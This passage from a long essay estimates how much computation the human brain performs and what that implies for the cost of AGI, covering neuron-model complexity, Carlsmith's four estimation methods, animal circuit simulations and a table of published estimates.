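Christiano also asked what the 60% for inventing the algorithms meant, since algorithms and computing power can substitute for each other, with better programs needing fewer chips. Sanders explained that he meant algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. If "realistic" rules out programs that need a million chips, the algorithm step has already removed many of the expensive cases, so a low cost should be more likely among those that remain. The ten equal ranges in the cost step don't seem to allow for this.

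Other critics estimated the cost of AI without comparing computers to the brain. One pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4 could already write text for much less than it cost to have a person write something similar at $25 an hour. Another supposed that an AGI might run on 32 A100 GPUs at 87 cents an hour each, or $27.84 an hour in total. Sanders answered that nobody knew whether 32 would be enough. That was a fair objection, but it applied equally to the claim that an AGI would need a million.

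### Why an hour of brain is not a task

Even a correct estimate of the brain's computation would give only the hourly cost of running that much computation. Employers pay for finished work, and a machine may take much more or less time than a person to do it.

Whether a machine is cheaper than a worker depends on its hourly cost, speed and success rate, not on how many FLOP/s a brain performs. Suppose a machine costs $274 an hour, about 11 times as much as a worker paid $25 an hour. If it finishes a two-hour job in three minutes, the job costs $13.70 instead of $50. If only one attempt in five is good enough, the average cost rises to $68.50, plus the cost of having somebody check the attempts. A machine that costs $2.74 an hour could also be poor value if it usually fails.

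A worker's brain also does much that the job doesn't require. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of a call centre worker, whose brain has to keep vision, smell and athletic reflexes running throughout a call. A machine could do without these functions, and needn't run at all between calls.

The formula can also underestimate a machine's cost, because it leaves out memory. By the lower estimate in the first section, the brain's synapses store 58 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so an AI that had to store as much as the synapses would need 725 H100s, at about $2,000 an hour, even if it needed only 10^15 FLOP/s, which a single H100 can supply.

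Running many copies of the AI on the same chips can solve most of this problem. Those 725 chips could do enough arithmetic for hundreds of copies at once, all using the same stored weights, which would bring the cost per copy back towards $2.74. But the company would need enough work to keep hundreds of copies busy. And if each copy kept changing its weights as it learned on the job, as people's brains do, the copies could share the stored weights only if each copy's changes were small enough to store separately.

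AI companies usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and chip rental prices moved in opposite directions during 2026, which suggests that the price of chips doesn't determine the price of AI's output. The price of a token doesn't determine the cost of a task either, because one model may use ten times as many tokens as another to do the same job.

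## How much of a neuron's detail matters

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied their estimate of the brain's computation by about 1,000 because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones. Chirimuuta doubts that any practical description of neurons will capture everything they contribute to thinking. Most forecasters expect very simple units to be enough. Who is right depends partly on how much of a cell's internal activity a machine would have to copy. Neuroscientists have been testing this for over twenty years, mostly on simulated cells.

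### Four levels of detail

The simplest model is the point neuron, which adds up its weighted inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. In a slightly richer model, each branch of the dendrites combines its own inputs, and the cell body then combines the results. A full electrical model divides the cell into hundreds of short segments and repeatedly recalculates the voltage and the state of the channels in each one. The most detailed models add chemistry, and the most extreme of these follow individual molecules.

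The table gives a rough cost for simulating one neuron in real time at each level.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- |
| Point neuron with 1,000 inputs | 1.0 × 10^6 |
| The same neuron with ten computing branches | 1.1 × 10^6 |
| Full electrical model | 10^9 to 10^12 |
| Model that follows molecules | 4 × 10^18 |

The first two rows use Carlsmith's example, which counts one FLOP for each addition and ten for each threshold or similar function. I assumed that the model updates every millisecond. The low figure in the third row comes from the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of how channels produce a spike. Solving them takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s for a single segment, so a cell with 639 segments needs nearly a billion. The high figure is the most arithmetic per neuron that a supercomputer could have done in the mouse cortex simulation described below. For the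 last row, I divided the neuroscientist Henry Markram's estimate for a molecular simulation of the whole brain by 100 billion neurons. Simulating one neuron at that level would take about ten machines as powerful as Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion.

Modeling branches that compute therefore adds very little to the computation needed, while modeling full electrical detail multiplies it by at least 1,000, and modeling molecules multiplies it by millions more. Carlsmith gives a reason to hope that a machine can do without most of this detail. Something that happens inside a cell can affect a person's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model that gets those signals right can leave out the rest. But some of the signals are chemical, as Cao stresses, and the relation between a cell's inputs and outputs might be very complicated.

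### Evidence that one neuron is a small network

Poirazi, Brannon and Mel (2003), in *Pyramidal neuron as two-layer neural network*, used a detailed simulation of a pyramidal cell from the hippocampus. Pyramidal cells are the main type of neuron in the mammalian forebrain. They activated dozens of synapses in varied patterns and recorded how often the cell fired. A simple two-layer network could predict the firing rate. In the first layer, each of several dozen thin dendrites responds weakly to a small input and much more strongly to a moderate one, then levels off. The second layer adds up these responses and applies a threshold.

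According to Carlsmith, the two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in firing, while a single-layer network, which treats the cell as a point neuron, explained 82%. Experiments on real rat neurons later supported the two-layer model. Inputs close together on one branch combined as the model predicted, while inputs on different branches simply added up. However, the model predicts only average firing rates, and the exact timing of spikes matters in some parts of the brain.

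Other types of neuron vary in how they process their inputs. *Challenging the point neuron dogma* argues that basket cells, which inhibit their neighbours, also do so in two stages. But *Diverse processing underlying frequency integration in midbrain neurons of barn owls* found that some neurons in a region where owls learn which direction a sound comes from behave much like the units of an artificial network.

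A single human neuron may also be able to compute the logical operation "exclusive or", which gives a yes if exactly one of two inputs is on. A point neuron can't compute this, because if either input alone is enough to pass the threshold, both together will pass it too. In *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons* (2020), Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues recorded from slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients with epilepsy or tumours. They discovered a kind of calcium spike in the dendrites that was largest when the input was just strong enough to trigger it, and shrank as the input grew. In four of the 12 cells where they could look for the effect, a stronger current into the dendrite made the cell body fire less.

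Gidon and colleagues demonstrated "exclusive or" in a computer model based on these recordings, not in a living cell. The model had two groups of 25 synapses on the same dendrite. Either group alone triggered a large dendritic spike, but the two together triggered a much smaller one. It is also unclear how often the result would reach other neurons, since in 20 of 37 recorded cells the dendritic spikes did not make the cell body fire. Even if human neurons do use this ability, copying it would take little computation, because three connected point neurons can compute "exclusive or".

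Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) give a much higher estimate of a neuron's complexity in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, which the journal *Neuron* published in 2021. They trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when a simulated pyramidal cell from a rat's cortex would fire. All the training data came from this full electrical simulation, so the study doesn't measure the effect of anything in living neurons that the simulation leaves out.

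The simulated cell received random signals at 1,278 synapses. Many network designs failed to imitate it, but one with seven layers of 128 units succeeded. It scored 0.991 on a standard measure of prediction, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network with one hidden unit scored 0.997 at imitating a simulated point neuron.

Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor. NMDA receptors respond to the neurotransmitter glutamate, but the current they let through also depends on the local voltage, which is affected by activity at neighbouring synapses. The current lasts for tens of milliseconds, so the cell's response also depends on its recent past. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units did as well as the seven-layer network had before the removal.

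Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, or 20,000 times as much as the point neuron in the table. He doesn't consider this strong evidence that brains compute that much. Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound, because their training might have missed a smaller one. Also, the neuron may not be able to do everything the network can, even if predicting it takes a network that large. A hurricane, for example, can't do the work of the supercomputer that might be needed to predict it.

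Beniaguev and colleagues suggest testing this more directly by teaching a real neuron a task that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron learned the task, that would be powerful evidence that simple models underestimate neurons. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith on the study, was very sceptical that it would.

### Much smaller copies of the same neuron

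Beniaguev and colleagues published their data so that others could look for a smaller network. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues reported one in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023). The seven-layer network had no memory, so it had to compute the cell's state each time from a long window of recent inputs. Spieler's model has a handful of memory units, each of which fades at its own rate. Every millisecond, a small network updates these memories based on their current values and the new inputs.

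A second version also uses the shape of the cell, adding up inputs that are close together on a branch before passing them to the small network. The table shows how many adjustable numbers each model needed to reach about the same accuracy. A point neuron would need one adjustable number per synapse.

| Model | Parameters | Parameters per synapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' seven-layer network | 10 million | 7,800 |
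| LSTM, a standard network with memory | 266,000 | 208 |
| Spieler and colleagues' model | 53,000 | 41 |
| Their version with branches | 8,104 | 6 |

If the model uses each parameter about once per millisecond, the smallest version needs roughly 1.6 × 10^7 FLOP/s, less than a thousandth as much as the seven-layer network. That is about 13 FLOP per synapse at each step, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed 1,000. They assumed 100 steps a second rather than 1,000, so the gap per second is smaller. Sanders had said that a smaller imitation of a neuron would be a reason to lower their estimate, and this model is a clear example.

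The neuron is still more complex than a point neuron. Spieler and colleagues found that an accurate copy needed 10 to 20 memory units, some of which had to hold information for at least 25 milliseconds. Accuracy fell considerably when they removed the hidden layer that lets inputs interact. The version with branches also did worse when it grouped synapses that weren't neighbours on the neuron, so the layout of the dendrites matters. These results fit the second level in the first table, with some memory added.

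Human neurons are larger than rat neurons, but the extra size may not add much to the computation needed. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes simulations in which a human cell could produce about 25 independent NMDA spikes at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. In Carlsmith's example, each computing branch adds 11 FLOP per step, so 25 branches would add 275 FLOP to the 10,000 needed to sum 10,000 inputs, an increase of less than 3%.

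The tree structure of dendrites also limits how much computation the branches can add. A cell can't have more branching computations than inputs, so the increase in this example is at most a factor of about 11. Most of the experts Carlsmith asked about this argument found it plausible, though one did not. The argument assumes that the model processes every input at every step. A program that does arithmetic only when a spike arrives would need far less computation to begin with, and updating the branches every millisecond could then increase that computation by a factor of 100 or even 1,000.

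The bigger weakness of this research is that Beniaguev's and Spieler's teams both imitated the same simulated cell, which doesn't learn and contains only the chemistry its programmers put in. Evidence from living cells is harder to get, because nobody can control thousands of synapses on a real neuron at once. Researchers usually inject a current into the cell body instead. According to a review that Carlsmith cites, simple models can then predict between 60% and 82% of the predictable spikes in pyramidal cells. But this method bypasses the dendrites, where most of the complexity is supposed to be.

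### Circuits, flies, worms and mice

Even if a model scores perfectly at predicting a neuron's spikes, we might not know whether it can do the neuron's job. For example, a model of the eye could match almost every signal and still miss the one that reveals a tiger in the bushes. We can therefore best test a model on one of the few circuits whose job we know.

A group of about 30 neurons controls the stomach muscles of crabs and their relatives. Carlsmith reports that models with a single segment per neuron can reproduce the group's rhythms. Researchers have also simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit, and found that very different settings can produce much the same rhythm. This suggests that a copy needn't match every property of the original. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, points out that the real one moves smoothly between modes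 of operation, which most models can't do.

In 2018, Anton Arkhipov and colleagues at the Allen Institute simulated 45,000 neurons from one layer of the mouse visual cortex. They modeled 10,000 of these in full electrical detail and compared the circuit's responses to images with recordings from mice. Then they replaced the detailed cells with point neurons. The simplified circuit still did reasonably well on many measurements, though its numerical agreement with the experiments got worse. The rules for which neurons connect to which were critical. Chirimuuta mentions this study as a surprising success for simple models.

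Two studies of fruit flies in 2024 relied on wiring even more heavily. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned a map of the adult fly's brain into a simulation of more than 125,000 point neurons, all with the same electrical properties. The strength of a connection depended only on the number of synapses, and whether it was excitatory or inhibitory depended only on the neurotransmitter. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the simulation predicted which other neurons would help the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on living flies confirmed most of the predictions they tested.

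Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 types of neuron in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion, representing each neuron by a single voltage. The map showed how the cells connect but not how each type behaves, so they found the missing numbers by training the network to detect motion in videos. The trained network's activity agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies, although the training used no recordings. Feeding reflexes and motion detection are simple compared with most human work, and neither model learns from experience as a fly does. Still, for these tasks, a wiring diagram and very simple neurons were enough to predict a lot.

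The worm *C. elegans* is the obvious counterexample. It has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. Yet Stephen Larson, who works on a project to simulate the worm, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what its nervous system does. A lack of computing power can't be the reason, because even at the highest estimate for full electrical models, simulating 302 neurons would take about 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, less than a thousandth of what the Fugaku supercomputer can do.

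Part of the problem is missing data. The worm's wiring diagram shows where its synapses are, but not how strong they are or whether they excite or inhibit. A simple model can include these properties as parameters, but someone has to measure their values. A model with too little detail has a different problem, because it leaves out something that matters and better measurements of its parameters can't make up for that.

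In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and measured how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release small proteins that reach cells they have no synapse with. A model that contains only synapses will therefore get some responses wrong, whatever strengths it assigns them. But modellers could represent these chemical signals as extra connections with their own strengths and delays, which would add very little computation. The results therefore don't establish that a model has to simulate the molecules themselves, even though it needs to include their effects.

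Detailed simulations can now include far more neurons than a worm has. In November 2025 a team from the Allen Institute and Japan's University of Electro-Communications presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the Fugaku supercomputer. It modeled each neuron in full electrical detail and took about 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Simulations that use point neurons can be even larger. By early 2026 researchers at Jülich in Germany were preparing to simulate about 20 billion point neurons, roughly as many as the human cortex has, on the JUPITER supercomputer.

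The mouse simulation doesn't behave like a mouse, though. Nobody has measured the strengths of all those connections, so it has the same problem as the worm on a far larger scale. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, Oláh, Pedersen and colleagues (2022) trained artificial networks to stand in for detailed neurons and make large circuits faster to run, but faster simulation doesn't supply the missing connection strengths.

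Carlsmith warns that the successes may not be typical. Simple models may work for crabs' stomachs and flies' eyes because those circuits are simple, while the circuits that nobody has managed to model may need more detail. Or scientists may have succeeded with these circuits first because their inputs and outputs are easy to identify and measure. Both explanations fit the evidence so far.

### Imitating a device and doing its job

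All these studies try to copy neurons, but an AI may not have to. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives an analogy in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, or it can simulate a pocket calculator's chip, transistor by transistor, and have the simulated calculator multiply them. Both methods give the same answer, but the simulation takes vastly more computation.

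Byrnes later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a games console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to imitate it perfectly in software struggled to run its games at full speed on a 3-gigahertz computer, which was 1,000 times faster. In the 1990s, people happily played the same games on 25-megahertz computers, using imitations that got some details wrong. A program that simulated games transistor by transistor couldn't run even *Pong*, from 1972, at full speed on the fastest computers of 2011.

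The computation needed to imitate a device depends enormously on how exact the copy has to be, and may be a very poor guide to the computation needed to do the same job. Byrnes therefore divides the brain estimate by about 100 for a programmer who understands the brain's learning methods and writes them directly for a chip. He admits he has no justification for this particular number.

One weakness in the comparison is that engineers designed the console so that its games would depend only on its 0s and 1s. The people who wrote the imitations knew this, so they could tell which details were safe to ignore, and they could fix any mistakes game by game. Nobody has a design for the brain, and Chirimuuta would say that it has no level at which the physical details stop mattering. Byrnes accepts part of this worry. If his estimate is far too low, he thinks the most likely reason is that researchers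 never discover some principle that makes the brain efficient, and have to make up for it with much more computation.

But Chirimuuta's reply is about copying. The laptop multiplies in a different way from the calculator, so the calculator example works even if nobody can simplify the calculator's chip. How much of a neuron's detail matters therefore affects the cost only of tasks that nobody has found another way to do.

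### How to test whether chemistry is needed

If blocking a chemical makes an animal fail at a task, that shows the animal's brain uses the chemical. It doesn't show that a machine would have to simulate the chemical in detail, because one extra number in each model neuron might have the same effect.

A better experiment would compare models of a circuit with a known function, such as the one that controls the crab's stomach. Researchers could build one model of the circuit's electrical activity and another that adds the chemical reactions inside the cells. They would fit both to the same recordings, then test them in conditions not covered by those recordings, such as a different temperature or a switch between modes. If only the model with chemistry still produced activity that would work the stomach properly, the chemistry would be contributing something that the electrical model lacked.

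The next step would be to improve the simpler model with as little extra computation as possible. The researchers could give each neuron a few slowly changing variables to summarise its chemistry, or add more neurons. *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (2026) already uses a similar method for electrical complexity. It builds networks out of Spieler's neurons and varies either the number of memory units in each neuron or the number of neurons, holding the other fixed. If the simpler model kept failing even with the added variables or neurons, and the model that includes the reactions kept succeeding, that would be good evidence that copying this circuit requires chemical detail. The difference in running costs would also give the figure that Chirimuuta's argument lacks.

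Even this would apply only to machines that work the way the circuit does. No experiment can show that a task itself needs chemistry, because that would require ruling out every other affordable way of doing it. But any task that today's AI systems do well can be done without the chemistry of neurons.

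## How much computation the whole brain does

The simplest way to estimate the whole brain's computation is to multiply the computation needed for one model neuron by the number of neurons. A brain of 100 billion point neurons, each with 1,000 inputs and updated every millisecond, needs about 10^17 FLOP/s. If every neuron needed Beniaguev's seven-layer network, the total would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. But most of the point neurons' arithmetic would be adding zeros, because hardly any synapses receive a spike in any one millisecond.

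Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, describes four ways to estimate how much computation the brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts and looked for an amount of computing power that would be enough for any cognitive task a brain can do. The minimum needed could be much lower.

### Counting spikes

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's parts. Its core is one multiplication:

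FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. So 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

Spikes take a lot of energy, which makes the low spike rate plausible even though some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second and several older estimates used 100 as the average. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that neurons in the cortex have enough energy for only about 0.16 spikes a second each. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active cells, so recordings may overstate the average.

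The low figure of 1 FLOP is enough if a spike only raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by the synapse's weight, which takes one addition. The high figure of 100 allows for more complicated effects. Sarpeshkar, for instance, counted 40 FLOP to model how a synapse's effect rises and fades over 20 milliseconds.

The computer also has to work out when each neuron fires. Neurons are thousands of times rarer than synapses, but a model may have to check each one 1,000 times a second even if it fires only once. If each neuron is as simple as a unit in an artificial network and the computer checks it every 10 milliseconds, this takes 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many real firing patterns, takes 10^15. Single-segment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons take 10^17, and Carlsmith thinks they are more detailed than the brain's tasks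 require. The range for firing is therefore 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same as for synapses.

How much computation learning requires is one of the largest uncertainties. Simple rules that adjust a synapse according to the recent activity of the neurons on either side take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Backpropagation roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. A more elaborate model, in which each synapse has several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the computation by up to 30. All of these fit within 100 FLOP per spike if the rest of the model is simple. However, the neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also tune its ion channels, which would require more computation because they considerably outnumber its synapses.

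Other kinds of signalling also matter to behaviour. In zebrafish, astrocytes build up a signal when the fish's efforts are failing, which eventually makes it change what it is doing. But a process can be important without needing much computation. Neuropeptides, the small proteins that some neurons release, spread slowly and affect whole groups of cells, and a nerve ending may need several hundred spikes to release a single packet of them. The brain also has only about as many non-neuronal cells as neurons. Carlsmith's best guess is that these signals together add little to the total. This partly answers Chirimuuta's worry about chemistry, because slow and widespread chemical effects take little computation to include. That answer would not apply if thinking depended on fast reactions inside each synapse, which neuroscientists still understand poorly.

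If these models capture everything that matters, 10^17 FLOP/s is enough, but this method can't show that so much is necessary. Neurons are noisy and many of them do similar things, so a machine might not have to model each one. Counting parts can also exaggerate how much computation a system does. NVIDIA's Rubin chip has 336 billion transistors, and if each could switch two billion times a second, together they would switch nearly 7 × 10^20 times a second. The chip's top speed, using its lowest-precision numbers, is 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP/s, about 20,000 times lower.

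### Scaling up from the eye and the visual cortex

The functional method takes the computation a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye that does the first stage of visual processing. He estimated that a computer could do the retina's job with 10^9 calculations a second. The brain is between 1,000 and a million times larger than the retina, depending on whether they are compared by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure therefore implies 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second for the whole brain.

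The retina does more than the edge and motion detection that Moravec assumed. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when something expected fails to appear, and adapts to changes in the light. Artificial networks that predict the firing of the retina's output cells capture more of these functions, and might need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina. Scaling that up gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain. Carlsmith is very unsure of these figures, partly because nobody knows how such networks would scale to a million output cells. The networks may also do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

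Other estimates use the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, takes about 10^9 FLOP to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories. People can recognise about ten images a second, and at that rate the classifier needs 10^10 FLOP/s. To scale this up to the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess how much of the brain's capacity goes into recognising images and how much more computation the classifier would need to match people at it.

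| | Low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the brain's capacity | 0.1–1% | 0.01–0.1% | 0.003–0.03% |
| Extra computation to match people | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| FLOP/s for the whole brain | 10^13–10^14 | 10^15–10^16 | 3 × 10^16–3 × 10^17 |

In the middle column, for example, matching people takes 100 × 10^10 = 10^12 FLOP/s, and dividing by 0.1% or 0.01% gives 10^15 or 10^16 FLOP/s.

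Carlsmith calls his inputs "very made-up" but still takes the results as weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low. An answer well above 10^17 would require assuming that the classifier uses only about a thousandth of the computation needed to model 1% of the primary visual cortex, itself a small part of the brain.

If a machine fully matched a piece of the brain, the computation it used would be enough for that piece. None of these machines had done so by 2020. Classifiers still made mistakes that people wouldn't, and the visual cortex also contributes to movement, prediction and learning. Scaling up from one piece to the whole brain also assumes that the rest needs about as much computation for its size. The retina is a doubtful guide to this because it is more specialised than most of the brain and changes less with experience.

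### Energy as a ceiling

The limit method starts from physics. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, called the Landauer limit:

*E* = *kT* ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules. Carlsmith takes the brain's power as 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.

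If each FLOP erased one bit, an ideal computer with the brain's power supply could do 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. An 8-bit operation that erased eight bits would reduce this to about 10^21. The multiplying circuits in today's digital chips erase hundreds of bits per operation, which would reduce it to about 10^19.

These figures limit what a digital computer could do with 20 watts, but they don't strictly limit how much computation it would take to match a brain, because the brain doesn't have to work by anything like FLOPs. In theory, a system can do very complicated computations while erasing hardly any bits, and a digital computer might need an enormous number of FLOPs to copy it.

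Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were nevertheless confident that the true requirement is far below the limit, because neurons spend so much energy on things other than computing. A typical spike in the cortex uses 10^10 to 10^11 times *kT*. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* points out that some of this energy only moves the signal along the axon, without computing anything. A 1998 study by Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times the minimum energy physically required for the information they handle. Dividing the brain's limit by those factors leaves roughly 10^14 to 10^17 bits a second. These figures are in bits rather than FLOPs, but they suggest that the brain does far less computation than the limit allows.

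### Traffic between neurons

The communication method uses the amount of information that moves around the brain as evidence of how much computing the brain does. A processor without enough data sits idle, and fast connections are wasted on a slow processor, so an efficient system should have some balance between communication and computing.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* measures communication within the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a standard measure of how fast a computer can follow links through a random network. If each spike arriving at a synapse counts as following one link, the brain performs about 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 TEPS. Eight supercomputers had between 500 and 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. At the same ratio, the brain would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

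Paul Christiano got a much lower figure by comparing the brain's internal communication with that of a computer chip, NVIDIA's V100. He roughly estimated that the brain's was similar or lower. The V100 does up to 10^14 FLOP/s, so perhaps the brain does no more than that.

The two results differ by a factor of at least 100, and neither is a bound. Supercomputers do hundreds of FLOPs per link because their designers found that arithmetic took fewer resources than communication, but brains evolved under different constraints. Some problems also need a lot of computing on very little data. RSA-240, a number that researchers factorised as a test of code-breaking, is only about 800 bits long, but finding its factors took the equivalent of one processor core running for about 900 years. Neurons probably don't solve problems like that, but we can't prove that from their traffic alone. Carlsmith did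 not check either estimate and discusses the method only briefly.

### Carlsmith's conclusion and the other estimates

Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to do the brain's tasks, given the right software. He gives less than a 10% chance that they require more than 10^21. He stresses that experts have no consensus, and that his way of finding interviewees may have favoured people who lean towards low figures. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's starting point of 10^20 to 10^21 is near the top of the range he takes seriously, and 100,000 to a million times the figure he thinks is probably enough.

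The table lists these results alongside other estimates. Most of the estimates from before 2020 come from Carlsmith's literature review. Some authors count "calculations" or "operations" rather than FLOPs, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

| Date | Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 | Moravec | Functional, from the retina | 10^14 |
| 1998 | Bostrom | Mechanistic, 100 spikes a second | 10^17 |
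| 2005 | Kurzweil | Functional, from hearing and the cerebellum | 10^14–10^15 |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation as a spiking network | 10^18 |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation of electrical detail (electrophysiology) | 10^22 |
| 2008 | Sandberg and Bostrom | Emulation of cell chemistry (metabolome) | 10^25 |
| About 2015 | AI Impacts | Communication | 10^16–3 × 10^17 |
| 2015 | Dettmers | Mechanistic, with computing dendrites | 10^21 |
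| 2018 | Markram | Emulation of molecules | 4 × 10^29 |
| 2019 | Drexler | Functional, from vision, speech and translation | 10^15 or less |
| 2020 | Carlsmith | All four, mainly mechanistic | 10^13–10^17, best guess 10^15 |
| 2023 | Byrnes | Mechanistic, adjusted for efficient software | 10^14 or less |
| 2023 | Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | Mechanistic, with complex neurons | 10^20–10^21 |

Byrnes gets a lower figure than Carlsmith mainly by choosing the low end of each range. He prefers 10^14 synapses to 10^15 because the higher figure comes from treating too many of the brain's neurons as if they were the large pyramidal cells of the cortex. The cortex has roughly 20 billion neurons with about 7,000 synapses each, or 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in total, which supports his choice. He also thinks 0.1 spikes a second and one FLOP per spike are closer to the truth. He gives a 75% chance that a single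 gaming PC from early 2023 could run an AGI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, once people had spent a few years making the software efficient.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not narrowed the range. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 9 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and 6 × 10^18 by a second calculation. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) reports a range of 10^15 to 10^17 and adopts 10^16 as a convenient unit, without claiming that this much computation would reproduce a mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses Carlsmith's 10^15.

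### Why the estimates differ so much

The highest estimates are for simulating the brain's molecules. Markram's is 4 × 10^29, and Sandberg and Bostrom's is 10^43 for their most extreme level, which simulates the random behaviour of single molecules. Moravec and Drexler estimated only the computation needed to do the brain's work, which matters more for the cost of AI.

People who agree that the goal is emulation still disagree about the level of detail. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on emulating brains, attendees, who were not a random sample of neuroscientists, placed the necessary level somewhere between a spiking network and the metabolome, which includes the concentrations of small molecules in each cell. The computation required at those two levels differs by seven orders of magnitude. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe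 the hardware needed for a faithful emulation as still "radically uncertain", because nobody knows which biological details matter.

Estimates based on synapses also depend on how many operations each synapse needs, and on whether it needs any when no spike arrives. The table shows the FLOP/s under different assumptions for a brain with 10^14 synapses, each receiving one spike a second.

| When the computer updates a synapse | 1 FLOP per update | 100 FLOP per update |
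| --- | --- | --- |
| Only when a spike arrives | 10^14 | 10^16 |
| Every millisecond | 10^17 | 10^19 |

These two choices change the estimate by a factor of 100,000. At the H100 rental price used earlier, the computation would cost between 27 cents and $27,400 an hour.

The same choice is most of the reason the 2025 estimate is high. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* multiplies 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP each, and then by 1,000 to 2,000, the maximum number of times a neuron could fire in a second. With Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second instead, the result would be about 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP per second.

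A neuron's silence carries information, but less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's comparison with a computer file suggests. If a neuron fires once in a second, and the timing matters to the nearest millisecond, the spike can occur at any of 1,000 moments. Its timing therefore conveys about 10 bits, whereas counting every millisecond as a separate bit would give 1,000. A file made up almost entirely of 0s compresses very well for the same reason.

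A program can often skip the time between spikes too. In a simple neuron model, the voltage decays along a known curve between spikes, so the computer can wait for the next spike and calculate the decay in one step. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when something happens reduces the computation for a whole brain by several orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller in dense networks that fire often, and Hodgkin–Huxley neurons are hard to simulate this way because their channels change continuously. Most software for today's chips also lacks good support for this method, so a simulation may do computation between spikes even when it doesn't need to. That extra computation is due to the software and chips, so it shouldn't count as computation the brain does.

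Zanichelli and colleagues also considered a simulation that updates everything at every step. They found that emulating a human brain with five-segment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons would need a very large cluster, but probably not one more powerful than xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 H100s could in theory do about 10^20 FLOP/s. Their model leaves out long-term learning, so the emulated brain could not form new memories.

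Experts disagree partly because they place the burden of proof differently. Neuroscientists who start from simple models ask for evidence that more detail is necessary, while others start from the cell's full complexity and want evidence that each simplification is safe. Too little is known about what most brain circuits do for either side to satisfy the other. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried the standard methods of neuroscience on a simulated 6502, a simple computer chip from the 1970s. They could observe and change anything in it, but the methods still failed to reveal how the chip processes information.

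### How much the brain stores

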